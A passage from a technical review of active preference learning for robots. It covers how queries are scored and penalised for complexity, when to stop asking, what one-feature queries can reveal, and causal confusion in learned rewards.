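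The inference about strength also assumes that a pair is easy to judge because its reward gap is large. Suppose one pair of coffee paths differs only in laptop distance, with a reward gap of 1.0, and another differs in four conflicting features, with a gap of 1.2. Evidence from Shubatt and Yang suggests that many people would find the first pair easier. The robot would then wrongly conclude that the first gap is larger. This difference in complexity would distort the learned weights even if the person made no mistakes.

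Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, change the model of the person instead of the question. They argue that people answer unreliably when two options are nearly identical and also when they are so different that there is little common ground for comparing them. Their model gives each person an ideal point in the space of features and assumes that people prefer whichever option lies closer to it. If a and b are the squared distances from the ideal to options A and B, then

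P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b − a) / (σ√(a² + b²)))),

where a higher σ means noisier answers. The division is what sets this apart from the usual model. A given difference between a and b counts for less when both options are far from what the person wants.

Imagine someone who would like a robot to pass 52 centimetres away from them. With σ = 0.3, the model makes the following predictions.

| Options | Squared distances from the ideal | Difference | Chance of picking the closer option |
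|---|---|---|---|
| 49.8 and 50.2 cm | 4.84 and 3.24 | 1.6 | 71% |
| 48 and 52 cm | 16 and 0 | 16 | 97% |
| 30 and 70 cm | 484 and 324 | 160 | 71% |

A model with constant noise would treat the last pair as by far the most reliable. In this one, the middle pair is best.

The method then constructs a query without searching a pool. It centres the two options on its current estimate of the ideal point and separates them in the direction where that estimate is least certain. It keeps them a moderate distance apart and reduces that distance as the uncertainty falls. The direction can easily involve several features at once. For instance, if the robot is unsure how someone balances the laptop against their own space, the two options will differ in both.

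Nadagouda and colleagues have stronger evidence that their method is fast than that its questions are easy to answer. One experiment used the recorded choices of three people who had each compared between 837 and 1,874 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. A version of the method restricted to those pairs predicted preferences about as well as a search that scored every pair, and it took much less time per query. In another experiment, which tuned the controller of a simulated wheeled robot, the method did best in every test.

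In the robot experiment, a program answered the queries in place of a person. It chose almost at random when two paths followed the target route about equally well, and reliably picked the better one when the difference was large. Its errors depended only on the difference in tracking error, so the experiment couldn't test whether people struggle to compare very dissimilar options. No person answered new queries in this work, and the claim that people struggle with such comparisons remains a plausible assumption.

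### Errors that the models don't predict

None of these models accounts for the number of features a person has to weigh. In the noisily rational model, the probability of each answer depends only on the reward gap, even when people can answer "about equal". Nadagouda and colleagues also take into account how far the options are from the ideal, but an option that misses it by two units on one feature is just as far away as one that misses it by one unit on each of four.

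A query therefore counts as easy whenever the reward gap is large, even if many features differ. Doubling every difference in the coffee query where all four features conflict gives Ψ = (2, −2, 4, −4). The reward gap is then 2.4 in favour of A under Weights 1 and 2.4 in favour of B under Weights 2, so the favoured answer has a 92 percent probability under each set of weights. The information gain is 0.59 bits, compared with 0.22 for the original two-feature query, so a robot that chooses between them by information gain will ask the four-feature question.

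The four-feature query is harder than the two-feature one by Shubatt and Yang's ratio. Doubling every difference in the four-feature query leaves its ratio at 0.46, while the two-feature query has a ratio of 0.75. If ease depended on this ratio alone, people would answer the four-feature query less reliably, and the robot would have made the wrong choice.

The Dutch health survey suggests a milder problem. Consistency there was about a quarter lower when the options differed in five attributes than when they differed in two. A loss of that size would lower the 92 percent to 86 percent and the information gain to 0.41 bits, still well above 0.22. The robot would then have chosen the better query, but it would treat the answer as stronger evidence than it was.

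The same loss would lead to wrong choices between queries with similar scores. A four-feature query with a reward gap of 1.4 scores higher than a two-feature query with a gap of 1.2, but people would answer 74 percent of the first kind correctly and 77 percent of the second.

Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is only as accurate as its model of the person. They suggest learning a separate model for each user, weighting the person's uncertainty more heavily in the information-gain formula, or subtracting a penalty for queries that are hard to interpret.

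## How can a method penalise complex queries?

A designer who wants simpler questions can charge the robot for complicated ones. Bıyık and colleagues proposed this in 2019, subtracting a cost from each query's information gain. The robot then asks the query with the highest net value:

net value = information gain − c(Q),

where c(Q) is the cost of query Q. The cost could reflect how long the query takes to answer, how many similar ones the person has already seen, or how hard it is to interpret. If every query costs the same, the robot asks the same questions as before, and the cost only affects when it stops. If costs differ between queries, the robot will sometimes give up information to ask a cheaper question.

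### The interpretability cost

For queries with two options, the researchers defined an interpretability cost that depends only on the feature difference:

c(Q) = ε − |largest entry of Ψ| + |second-largest entry of Ψ|.

The penalty uses the absolute values of both entries. It equals ε minus the query's margin, which is the gap between the largest and second-largest entries. The penalty is therefore low when one feature changes much more than any other, and high when a second feature changes nearly as much. A query with no margin has a penalty of ε.

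| Ψ | Features that differ | Cost | Largest entry's share of all differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | ε − 1 | 40% |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 4 | ε − 0.8 | 75% |
| (0.3, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | ε − 0.3 | 100% |
| (0.9, 0.8, 0, 0) | 2 | ε − 0.1 | 53% |

The query (2, 1, 1, 1) has the lowest penalty in the table, although all four features differ and even its smaller differences exceed any in the other rows. Its penalty is lower than that of the only query in which a single feature differs. The penalty falls as the gap between the largest and second-largest differences grows. The formula doesn't count how many features differ, and it ignores any difference below the second largest, so (0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8) gets the same penalty as (0.9, 0.8, 0, 0).

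Ranking queries by the share in the last column instead would put the one-feature query at the top and (2, 1, 1, 1) at the bottom. But every one-feature query has a share of 100 percent, even the choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, a difference nobody can see. The margin handles that case better because it penalises a tiny difference in one feature almost as heavily as showing the same path twice. In effect, the formula favours a large difference that comes mostly from one feature, but a very large difference can make up for being spread across several.

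Shubatt and Yang found that conflict between features makes comparisons harder, but the formula drops the signs and so can't detect such conflict. In the coffee query (0, 0, 2, 1.9), path A stays farther from both the laptop and the person. In (0, 0, 2, −1.9), it stays farther from the laptop but comes closer to the person. Someone who cares equally about both distances would find the first choice obvious and the second nearly impossible, but the formula gives both queries the same value, ε − 0.1.

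### Feature units and bits

The interpretability cost also depends on the units the designer chooses for each feature. Suppose two paths differ by 0.3 metres in distance to the laptop and by 5 degrees in the tilt of the cup. Tilt dominates with a margin of 4.7 if distance is measured in metres, but distance dominates with a margin of 25 if it is measured in centimetres. Rescaling the weights can keep every reward the same after a change of units, but it can't correct the interpretability cost, which doesn't include the weights.

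Bıyık and colleagues scaled each feature to have a variance of 1 when the robot acts at random, so one unit is one standard deviation of the robot's random behaviour. This is a sensible default, but it doesn't account for what people notice. If random movements barely tilt the cup, a tilt too slight to see could count as a whole unit.

Nonlinear features add to the problem. One feature in the driving simulation is the average of exp(−30d²), where d is the car's distance from the nearest lane centre. Moving the car from the centre to a distance of 0.2 lowers this feature by 0.70, while moving it from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers it by only 0.07. Both shifts look the same size to a viewer, but the first counts ten times as much towards the margin. A better unit would be the smallest change that people can reliably notice in each feature, but finding it would require measurements.

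Even with well-chosen feature units, the formula subtracts these units from bits, so it assumes that one extra unit of margin is worth exactly one bit of information. Nothing in the theory supports this rate, and it can make the robot choose badly. Suppose that Weights 1 and Weights 2 are again equally likely, and compare the original coffee query with one that differs only in laptop distance.

| Ψ (height, tilt, laptop, person) | Information gain | Margin | Net value |
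|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 2, −2) | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 − ε |
| (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0.05 | 2 | 2.05 − ε |
| (0, 0, 0.25, 0) | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.251 − ε |

The robot would ask the laptop-only query, which teaches it about a quarter as much. That might be worthwhile if people answered it far more reliably. But the robot would also rank the last query above the original one, even though the answer would teach it almost nothing and the difference the query asks about may be hard to see.

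The imbalance gets worse in a large pool. An answer gives at most one bit of information, so a query whose margin is more than one unit below the widest in the pool can never be chosen, however informative it is. With features scaled to a variance of 1, the difference between two independent random paths has a standard deviation of about 1.4 on each feature. A pool of 500,000 pairs will therefore probably contain some with margins of several units, and most of the other pairs could then never be chosen.

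An obvious fix is to multiply the margin by a number, λ, that sets how much it counts relative to information gain. In the coffee example, the robot would go back to the original query if λ were below about 0.08. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) uses this kind of scale factor in one of its comparison methods to make the burden of asking a person comparable with information gain. Choosing λ well would require data on how much more accurately people answer as the margin grows, and nobody seems to have collected any.

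### When should the robot stop asking?

The robot can also use the cost to decide when to stop asking queries. Dimitrakakis and Savu-Krohn (2007), in *Cost-minimising strategies for data labelling*, had already studied when to stop paying for labels in supervised learning. For preference queries, Bıyık and colleagues propose stopping as soon as even the best available query has negative net value. They state a theorem that this rule is optimal when the robot selects queries by information gain.

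If the best current query has a negative net value, the proof shows that any plan to ask several more queries does too. The total information from a plan is the gain from its first answer, plus the gain from its second answer given the first, and so on. Answers tend to overlap, so a query provides no more information on average after the others than it would now. Each query therefore adds no more net value than the best current one, and a plan of five has at most five times that negative value. If the best net value is zero or more, asking that query can't lower the expected total, so the robot has no reason to stop.

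The step about overlap works for a list of queries fixed in advance, but a robot can also choose each query after hearing the previous answer, which can make a difference. For example, there might be two equally common kinds of user. One prefers the cup high and cares about the robot's distance to the laptop. The other prefers the cup low and cares about the robot's distance to themselves. The robot doesn't know which kind it's serving, or whether the user wants it to pass nearer or farther.

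Suppose the robot can ask only about height, distance to the laptop or distance to the person, with a penalty of 0.6 bits per query. People answer the height query according to their preference 89 percent of the time, so it provides 0.5 bits of information. The laptop and person queries also provide 0.5 bits each, because users who care about the object in question answer with near certainty and the others guess. If the height answer suggests that the user cares about the laptop, the laptop query's value rises to 0.89 bits, and the opposite answer does the same for the person query.

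| Plan | Expected information | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask any one query | 0.50 | 0.6 | −0.10 |
| Ask about height, then always about the laptop | 1.00 | 1.2 | −0.20 |
| Ask about height, then choose the follow-up to suit the answer | 1.39 | 1.2 | +0.19 |

Under the rule, the robot stops before it starts, even though the last plan is worth carrying out. The proof does not account for queries that depend on earlier answers. The same problem led Bıyık and colleagues to withdraw their guarantee for choosing queries one at a time, but they kept the stopping theorem in the journal version. The rule is right to continue whenever the best net value is zero or more, but it can stop too early.

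It also relies on finding the best query. A search that misses it may return a negative value even though a worthwhile question remains. The researchers note that the theorem doesn't carry over easily to volume removal. One reason is that two identical paths always get the top volume removal score under forced choice, so the score never shows that the robot has run out of useful questions.

With the interpretability cost, the rule works only if ε falls in a narrow range. As the robot learns, information gains shrink towards zero, but the margins in a fixed pool stay the same. Let M be the widest margin. If ε is below M, the query with that margin keeps a positive net value even when its answer teaches the robot nothing, so the robot never stops asking. If ε is above M + 1, the robot never asks anything. A designer therefore can't set ε to reflect the value of a person's time, as they could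 with a constant cost, where ε is the smallest number of bits that makes a question worth asking.

### What the simulations measured

To choose ε, Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 users and found the query at which each user's alignment score levelled off, meaning that three scores in a row fell within 0.02 of each other. For each user, they recorded the ε that would have made the best net value zero at that query. They then averaged the 100 values and tested the average on 100 new simulated users in each of the four environments.

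This procedure needs the true weights, so a designer can tune ε only on simulated people. It can also treat a stall as the end of learning, because three scores near 0.6 meet the criterion just as three near 0.95 do.

The researchers judged the rule by cumulative net value, which is the information gain minus the cost, summed over all queries asked. In every environment, the robot stopped near the peak of this total. This is largely to be expected, because a running total peaks when the next amount turns negative, which is also when the rule stops. The rule will therefore stop near the peak as long as net values decline fairly steadily. The simulations suggest that they do, and that an ε tuned on one set of users works for another.

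The simulation results provide little evidence about interpretability. A constant penalty, which doesn't affect which queries the robot asks, gave similar results. The simulated users also followed the noisily rational model, so they found a query with a wide margin no easier than any other with the same reward gap. Under that model, the robot by definition expects to learn most from the query with the highest information gain, so penalising complex queries can only reduce what it expects to learn from its next question. The effect might be different with real people.

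No one seems to have answered a query chosen with the interpretability cost. The journal version used a constant cost unless otherwise noted, and used the interpretability cost only in the stopping simulations. The researchers wrote that queries chosen with this cost "may prove more interpretable" and might also speed up learning, but they tested neither idea.

Little later work has used the interpretability cost. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık's 2022 thesis, repeats it along with the stopping simulations. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), a software library for preference-based learning, offers five rules for selecting queries, including volume removal and information gain, but does not include the interpretability cost. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) and recent work by Merker and colleagues both select queries by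 information gain without this penalty.

### Counting features, or limiting them

A more direct penalty would count the features that differ. Almost every pair of robot paths differs at least slightly in every feature, so the count needs a threshold. If differences below 0.2 don't count, (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) becomes a one-feature query and (2, 1, 1, 1) remains a four-feature query. This fits the everyday meaning of complexity better than the margin does, but a difference of 0.21 counts in full while one of 0.19 doesn't count at all. Like the margin, the count also needs a weight before it can be subtracted from information gain.

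A designer can avoid setting an exchange rate between information and complexity by using complexity only to break ties. *A Theory of Interactive Debugging of Knowledge Bases in Monotonic Logics* (2016) suggests this for a different kind of query, in which a person says whether a logical statement should hold. Among queries that score equally well, the program can pick the one with the fewest logical connectives and quantifiers. Exact ties are rare when queries compare robot paths, but a robot could collect all the queries that its model scores within 0.02 bits of the best and ask the one in which the fewest features differ.

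A stricter method is a hard limit, where the robot searches only the pairs in which, say, no more than two features differ by more than the threshold. Jonker and colleagues used a similar limit in their Dutch health survey, letting two of five attributes differ. The limit guarantees simple questions and is easy to explain, but it rules out a slightly more complex query even when the robot would learn far more from it. It may also leave few pairs to choose from if the features tend to change together. In the tossing simulation, for instance, the features are the object's distance, its height, its number of flips and how close it lands to a basket, and a change in the throw will usually affect several of these.

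Merker and colleagues simplify the model of the person's answer instead of the pair of paths. Before each query, their robot decides which features the person will pay attention to and gives each feature a reliability number. A value of zero removes the feature from the predicted choice. In the original coffee query, the robot could assign zero to distance from the person and treat the answer as being only about the laptop.

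This leaves the robot free to use pairs that differ in several features, but it depends on people ignoring the other features. If someone picks path B because it stays farther from them, the robot will treat the answer as evidence that they want the arm closer to the laptop. A penalty on the paths themselves avoids this risk, because the paths then hardly differ in their other features.

### Charging for time and effort

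Another option is to measure how much effort a question takes to answer. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) estimates this for each type of feedback from people's response times. If a pairwise comparison takes 1 unit of effort, setting acceptable and ideal limits with sliders took about 3, ranking all the options took 4 and ranking some of them took 5. The partial ranking was slower than the full one, probably because people first had to decide which options to rank. The designers had assumed 2 units for setting the limits, which shows that assumed values can be wrong, although correcting them didn't change which method performed best in this case.

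A method could also account for how long each comparison takes to answer. Shubatt and Yang found that people took longer when the features conflicted, so a robot could learn to predict answer times and choose the queries that provide the most bits per second. Suppose a one-feature query provides 0.15 bits in 6 seconds and a four-feature query provides 0.22 bits in 12 seconds. The four-feature query provides more information per answer, but if the gains stayed constant, a minute of one-feature queries would provide about 1.5 bits, compared with 1.1 for four-feature queries. This comparison doesn't require an arbitrary exchange rate between information and time. However, a quick answer may also come from someone who guessed or looked at only one feature, so the robot would need to track reliability as well as time.

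*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) also divides instead of subtracting. Its robot chooses between types of feedback by dividing the information gain of each by the logarithm of its cost. The costs are 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for an approval or rejection. With these costs, the robot asked for more approvals and achieved the best average accuracy for the total cost across the simulated tasks.

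The logarithm makes the result depend on the units of cost. A comparison costs twice as much as an approval, but needs to provide only 1.43 times as much information to be chosen. If all the costs were ten times higher, a comparison would need to provide only 1.18 times as much. Since every comparison costs 10, the method chooses between a one-feature query and a four-feature query only by their information gain.

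### Asking a language model which queries are easy

*MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025) uses a language model to judge whether a person can answer a query. The person first describes what they want in ordinary words, such as a safe and scenic route. The language model turns this description into candidate weights on a list of concepts, and the person's comparisons then refine the weights. The person can also explain their choices, skip a query, or say why it was difficult.

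To choose the next query, the system ranks all the pairs by a standard score and shortlists the top K. It then asks the language model, for each pair in order, whether the person could answer it, given their earlier remarks about difficulty. The person sees the first query that the model approves, or the top-ranked query if it rejects them all. Because ease only filters the shortlist, nobody has to express its value in bits. The filter can also use reasons that a formula based on Ψ would miss, such as a remark that two routes were too similar in safety.

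The researchers tested this with simulated people in two settings, planning routes on real road maps and moving a robot around a household grid. A simulated person couldn't answer when the two options were too close on the two concepts that mattered most to them. In the routing task, the filter raised the share of queries the person could answer from 43 to 58 percent and made predictions of their preferences clearly more accurate. In the household task, it produced only two or three more answers over 30 queries and improved accuracy modestly.

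The language model's errors limit the gain. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best overall of the models tested, approved 72 percent of the answerable routing queries and rejected 62 percent of the unanswerable ones. Of 100 top-ranked queries, 43 are answerable, and the model approves about 31 of these and wrongly approves about 22 of the other 57. So about 59 percent of the approved queries are answerable, close to the 58 percent in the experiment. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, was too inaccurate to help. These models are from 2024, and current ones may well do better.

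The ranking that the filter is applied to is also poorly suited to this purpose. The published score averages, over the candidate weights, the chance that the person picks the option with the lower reward. Like the volume-removal score, it's highest for two identical options. Mahmud and colleagues noticed that their top-ranked queries were harder than average. In the routing task, about 64 percent of all queries were answerable, so queries picked at random would have been easier than the filtered ones, though perhaps less informative. The experiments didn't combine the filter with information gain, which already avoids near-ties. No real person has tried the system.

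## What can one-feature queries teach, and what can they not?

Most of these methods steer the robot towards queries in which few features matter, and the one-feature query is the extreme case. We can work out in theory what a robot could learn from it, and how much harder to answer a multi-feature query has to be before the one-feature query is the better choice.

### Signs without sizes

When only feature k differs, the reward gap is w_k × Ψ_k, and a person who never makes mistakes picks A whenever this is positive. A weight ten times larger makes the gap ten times larger but doesn't change this person's answer. The robot therefore learns the weight's sign (whether the person wants more or less of the feature) but nothing about its size.

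Two people with weights (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) both want more of each feature, so they give the same answers to every one-feature query. The query Ψ = (1, −1) separates them, because the reward gap is 0.2 for the first person and −0.2 for the second. Likewise, the two candidates in the coffee example, Weights 1 and Weights 2, both give higher reward when the cup is low, level and far from the laptop and the person, so error-free answers to one-feature queries could never show which distance matters more.

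With four features, four error-free answers determine all the signs, and further one-feature queries add nothing. If every direction of w was equally likely at the start, knowing the signs gives an average alignment score of 0.72. That's a decent start for four questions, but designers often know the signs already. For example, they know that people don't want their coffee tilted. One-feature queries are more useful for a feature like speed, where people disagree about whether faster is better.

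### What errors add

Real people make fewer mistakes when a feature matters more to them, so a robot can estimate the size of a weight from how often someone picks the worse option. The table shows how well this works when the robot must tell the same two people apart and initially considers them equally likely. The last column gives roughly how many answers it needs to become 95 percent confident.

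| Ψ | (0.8, 0.6) picks A | (0.6, 0.8) picks A | Information gain (bits) | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 69% | 65% | 0.002 | 660 |
| (5, 0) | 98% | 95% | 0.005 | 200 |
| (1, −1) | 55% | 45% | 0.007 | 150 |
| (5, −5) | 73% | 27% | 0.16 | 7 |

Larger differences make the two-feature query much more informative. They help the one-feature query only up to a point, because both people soon pick A nearly every time. No one-feature query can provide more than about 0.006 bits here. Making the question clearer doesn't help, because the robot learns from people's errors in this case and a clear question prevents them.

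Uneven reliability also does more harm here, because error rates are the robot's only evidence about the sizes of the weights.

### The price of asking about one feature at a time

The usual measure of how precisely answers determine the weights is Fisher information. The Stanford slides give it for a single comparison as

p(1 − p) ΨΨᵀ,

where p is the probability of picking A. This is a table with one row and one column for each feature. The diagonal entry for feature k is p(1 − p)Ψ_k², the information about that feature's weight. The other entries show how far the answer mixes up the effects of two features.

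Suppose there are d features, every difference is 1, −1 or 0, and the weights are small enough that p stays near one half, so p(1 − p) is about 1/4. A one-feature query then provides 1/4 of a unit of information about one weight and none about the others. If the robot divides n such queries equally among the features, it gets n/(4d) units about each weight. If all d features differ in every query, each answer provides 1/4 of a unit about every weight, so n answers provide n/4 units about each.

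A single answer to such a query can't show which feature was responsible, but a balanced set of queries can. With four features, the robot could use these four patterns:

| Query | Height | Tilt | Laptop | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Any two features have matching signs in two of the queries and opposite signs in the other two, so the mixed entries cancel. The robot therefore gets the full n/4 units of information about each weight, d times as much as it gets from one-feature queries. After 64 answers, the standard error of each weight is about 0.25 with the balanced queries and 0.5 with one-feature queries.

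This assumes that people answer both kinds equally reliably. Suppose instead that complexity multiplies a person's sensitivity to reward by β, a number below 1, so that

P(the person picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·Ψ)).

The information in each answer is now β²p(1 − p)ΨΨᵀ. Balanced multi-feature queries provide dβ² times as much information about each weight as one-feature queries do, so the two break even when

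β² = 1/d.

With four features, the break-even β is one half, so one-feature queries are better only if four simultaneous differences cut people's sensitivity by more than half. The break-even is 0.71 with two features and 0.33 with nine. As features are added, sensitivity must therefore fall further before one-feature queries are better, although people presumably also find the comparisons harder.

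A similar calculation compares queries in which k features differ with queries in which m differ, and the break-even is at β² = k/m. For two and five features, this gives β = 0.63. In the Dutch health survey, respondents were about 75 percent as consistent with five differences as with two when the text was plain, and 61 percent as consistent when both versions used shades of purple. By this rough measure, the questions with five differences were still more informative in plain text, while the two versions were about equally informative when colour was used.

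The break-even also depends on how long queries take to answer. If a four-feature query takes twice as long as a one-feature query, the robot can ask two one-feature queries in the same time, and the break-even rises from 0.5 to 0.71.

The small-weights assumption doesn't matter much. If all four weights are 0.5, the first balanced query has a reward gap of 2 and a fairly predictable answer, which reduces the advantage at equal sensitivity from 4 times to about 3.2. But the break-even stays close to one half because less sensitive people give less predictable answers.

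The limit on each difference matters much more. While p stays near one half, information grows with the square of Ψ, so if the robot can double the difference in a one-feature query, it gets four times the information, which cancels the advantage of the four-feature query. A designer who wants one-feature queries should still look for large differences, which are also easier to see.

We can also compare the bits in each answer. If the robot considers both answers equally likely and the person is wrong 5 percent of the time, an answer carries

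1 − H(0.05) = 0.71 bits.

An answer with a 20 percent chance of error carries 0.28 bits, so one clear answer, with a 5 percent chance of error, carries about as much information as two and a half confusing ones. Under the noisily rational model, halving a person's sensitivity raises a 5 percent error rate to about 19 percent, so these figures roughly describe the loss of sensitivity at which four-feature queries break even.

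But an answer provides 0.71 bits only while the robot can't predict it, and the robot can predict clear answers to a one-feature query once it has learned the sign of that feature's weight.

### When features move together

If a query varies only the distance to the laptop, the robot knows the answer was about that distance. If several features differ, the robot has to work out from many answers which ones mattered, and it can't do so when the features always change together. This advantage of one-feature queries doesn't show up in balanced sets.

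Suppose the laptop and the person are on the same side of the table, and every centimetre farther from one is also a centimetre farther from the other. Each Ψ then has the form (0, 0, c, c), and the reward gap is c times the sum of the two weights. That sum is 0.8 under both Weights 1 and Weights 2, so the two candidates predict the same answers to every query. A robot that learns the wrong weights will still behave well in this arrangement, but it may behave badly if somebody moves the laptop to the other side of the table, because the two distances will no longer increase together.

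Features that usually move together, but not always, cause a milder version of this problem. When the differences in two features have a correlation of ρ, the information about each weight is multiplied by 1 − ρ². Two-feature queries start with twice the information of one-feature queries, so they lose their advantage at a correlation of 0.71. At 0.95, they provide about a fifth as much information as one-feature queries.

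Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, make the same point about preference learning in general. A learner cannot separate the effects of two perfectly correlated features, and it needs far more data when features are strongly correlated. They recommend targeted interventions, in which researchers deliberately change particular features instead of relying on whatever comparisons are available.

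In this failure, called causal confusion, the learner credits a feature that only accompanies the one people care about. Tien, He and colleagues studied it in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), using three simulated tasks in which a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch on a person's arm. A program compared recorded movements according to the true reward, and a neural network learned a reward from 52,326 of these comparisons. The researchers then trained one robot to maximise the learned reward and another to maximise the true one.

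| Task | Learned reward predicts new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards predicted preferences very well but still produced bad behaviour. They gave the failing robots higher scores than the successful ones, so the fault lay in the rewards, not the later training. Testing on new comparisons couldn't reveal the problem, because they contained the same correlations as the old ones. Robots trained to maximise the learned rewards moved in ways that the recordings had never included.

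In the reaching task, the reward should have depended only on distance to the target and on effort. But in the recordings, fast joint movement happened to accompany high reward slightly more often than not, so the network learned to reward it a little. The robot folded its arm and spun very fast. When the researchers removed irrelevant features like joint speed from the network's input, performance improved greatly.

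The feeding robot made a subtler mistake. The signed distance from the spoon to the mouth is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. In nearly all the recordings the spoon approached from the front, so moving closer to the mouth also lowered the signed distance. The network gave higher rewards to lower signed distances, so the robot tried to move the spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head. Removing irrelevant features didn't help, because the spoon's position is relevant.

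Tien and colleagues also added errors to the program's answers. When the errors followed the noisily rational model, prediction accuracy was at least as high as with perfect answers, but the resulting behaviour was far worse. If complex queries cause more errors, they may therefore harm behaviour more than the usual accuracy tests would show.

None of these experiments tried one-feature queries, but we can guess where they would have helped. Two reaching movements that differed only in joint speed would have received about equal numbers of votes, and the network could have learned to ignore speed. In the feeding task, isolating the spoon's position wouldn't have been enough, because signed distance and true distance change together as long as the spoon stays in front of the face. Only a comparison with the spoon behind the head could separate them. The robot needs queries that cover the situations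 it might reach, as well as queries that isolate features.

Choosing queries by information gain doesn't reliably prevent causal confusion either. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid-world tasks with misleading correlations. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. The water calms when the agent reaches its goal and stops, so a learner may reward calm water, which the agent can produce by stopping anywhere.

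Information gain and volume removal often did no better than ordinary preference learning on these tasks. This makes sense, because the learner could choose only from existing recordings. If few of them show agents stopping in the wrong place, a better selection rule can't help much. A new method, which chose recordings by information gain and then sorted them into a complete ranking, got the highest average score on five of the six tasks. The evidence for its advantage is fairly weak, because there were only five runs per task and p-values were as high as 0.1.

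Another approach is to have people explain their answers. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) pairs each preference with a stated reason, such as the smoothness of a movement, and uses the reason to guide which aspects of the movement are credited for the preference. The missing information comes from the person, so the two options don't need to be changed.

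### Varying two or three features

Long before robots queried people about their preferences, decision analysts used a compromise, varying a few attributes and holding the rest fixed. The central question in *Tradeoffs Under Certainty* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1993) is how much of one objective a person would give up for a fixed improvement in another.

The coffee robot could ask how much closer to the laptop someone would let the arm pass if it stayed 10 centimetres farther from them, with height and tilt unchanged. If the answer is 7 centimetres, then 7 centimetres of laptop distance matter as much as 10 centimetres of personal distance, so the laptop weight is about 1.4 times the personal-distance weight. Three such ratios determine all four weights except for their overall scale, if the robot knows the signs. Comparison queries can approach the same answer in steps, by offering 5 centimetres,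 then 8, and so on.

Aalto University's *Smart Choices* outlines the even-swaps method, which also relies on trade-offs between two attributes. The decision maker makes two alternatives equal on one attribute and compensates by adjusting another, which leaves one fewer difference to consider.

These questions work well only if the trade-off doesn't depend on the values at which the other attributes are fixed. Keeney (1976), in *Preference Models of Environmental Impact*, calls this preferential independence. It always holds under the linear reward in the coffee example, but may not for a real person. Someone might let a level cup pass close to the laptop in exchange for more personal space, but refuse the same exchange when the cup is tilted. A robot that asked only about level cups would then learn a ratio that doesn't apply to tilted ones.

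Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, allow for such interactions by dividing the attributes into groups that may overlap. Tilt and laptop distance could form one group because a spill matters more near the laptop. A local query varies the attributes in one group and fixes any others that share a group with them, and the person can ignore all other attributes.

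But local queries have the same limitation as one-feature queries. They show how someone ranks the possibilities within a group and, if the questions are suitable, how far apart those possibilities are, but they leave each group on its own scale. Braziunas and Boutilier need some queries about complete options to put the groups on a common scale, and they call these queries unavoidable.

These queries may be easier than they sound. A second paper, *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012), includes a comparison in which each option has favourable or unfavourable values in one group of features and reference values everywhere else. If each group contains one feature, the two options differ in only two features. For the coffee robot, one path would stay unusually far from the laptop, the other unusually far from the person, and both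 would have ordinary values for everything else.

The researchers tested several strategies on a simulated car-rental problem with 26 attributes in 13 groups. They measured the greatest loss a customer could suffer from the program's recommendation, given what the program had learned so far. Most strategies that used only local queries cut this loss from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. Only strategies that also asked about complete options reduced it to zero. A robot that needs a good choice but not a perfect one could therefore learn much of what it needs from local queries.

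That result came from simulated customers who made no mistakes, and the program started with rough limits on how much each group mattered. The best local strategies also relied on gambles, in which the customer chooses between a guaranteed outcome and a chance of a better or worse one. Gambles would be awkward to show as two videos of a robot. A strategy that used only plain local comparisons was effective for about ten questions and then fell behind.

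The two-feature compromise still looks promising for robots. A two-feature query provides half as much information about the weights, on average, as a balanced four-feature query, so it breaks even if the two extra differences reduce people's sensitivity to 71 percent of its two-feature level. Unlike a one-feature query, it can reveal the relative size of two weights without relying on errors. But it must set the features against each other to do so, and Shubatt and Yang's evidence suggests that this kind of conflict is what makes comparisons hard.

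### Changing the room instead of the path

All of this assumes that the robot can change one feature of a path without changing the others. But a path's features usually change together, as when the arm swings wide of the laptop, because they all depend on one movement that has to obey physics and complete the task.

The positions of objects also limit the possible comparisons. When the laptop and the person were on the same side of the path, the robot could learn only the sum of their weights. If they are on opposite sides, moving a centimetre away from one means moving a centimetre towards the other. Each Ψ then has the form (0, 0, c, −c), so the robot can learn only about the difference between the weights. If it can ask queries in both arrangements, it can work out both weights, even though two features differ in every query.

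*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) varies the environment as well as the paths. The method draws many sets of weights from the robot's current beliefs and keeps those that differ most from one another. For each set, it computes the path that would be best if those weights were correct, then it picks the pair of paths with the highest information gain. It repeats this in different simulated environments and selects the one with the most informative pair. The search can move objects on a table, change the surfaces of roads or adjust the wind in a lunar-landing game.

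Using ten simulated users per task, the researchers compared their method with one that chose queries by information gain from random movements and one that made random variations on the behaviour that looked best so far. The new method was the most accurate in all three tasks. The correlation between its estimated rewards and the true ones was 0.998 in the landing game, 0.979 on the table and 0.906 on the roads. Accuracy fell or learning slowed when the researchers removed either the search over environments or the paths based on different weights.

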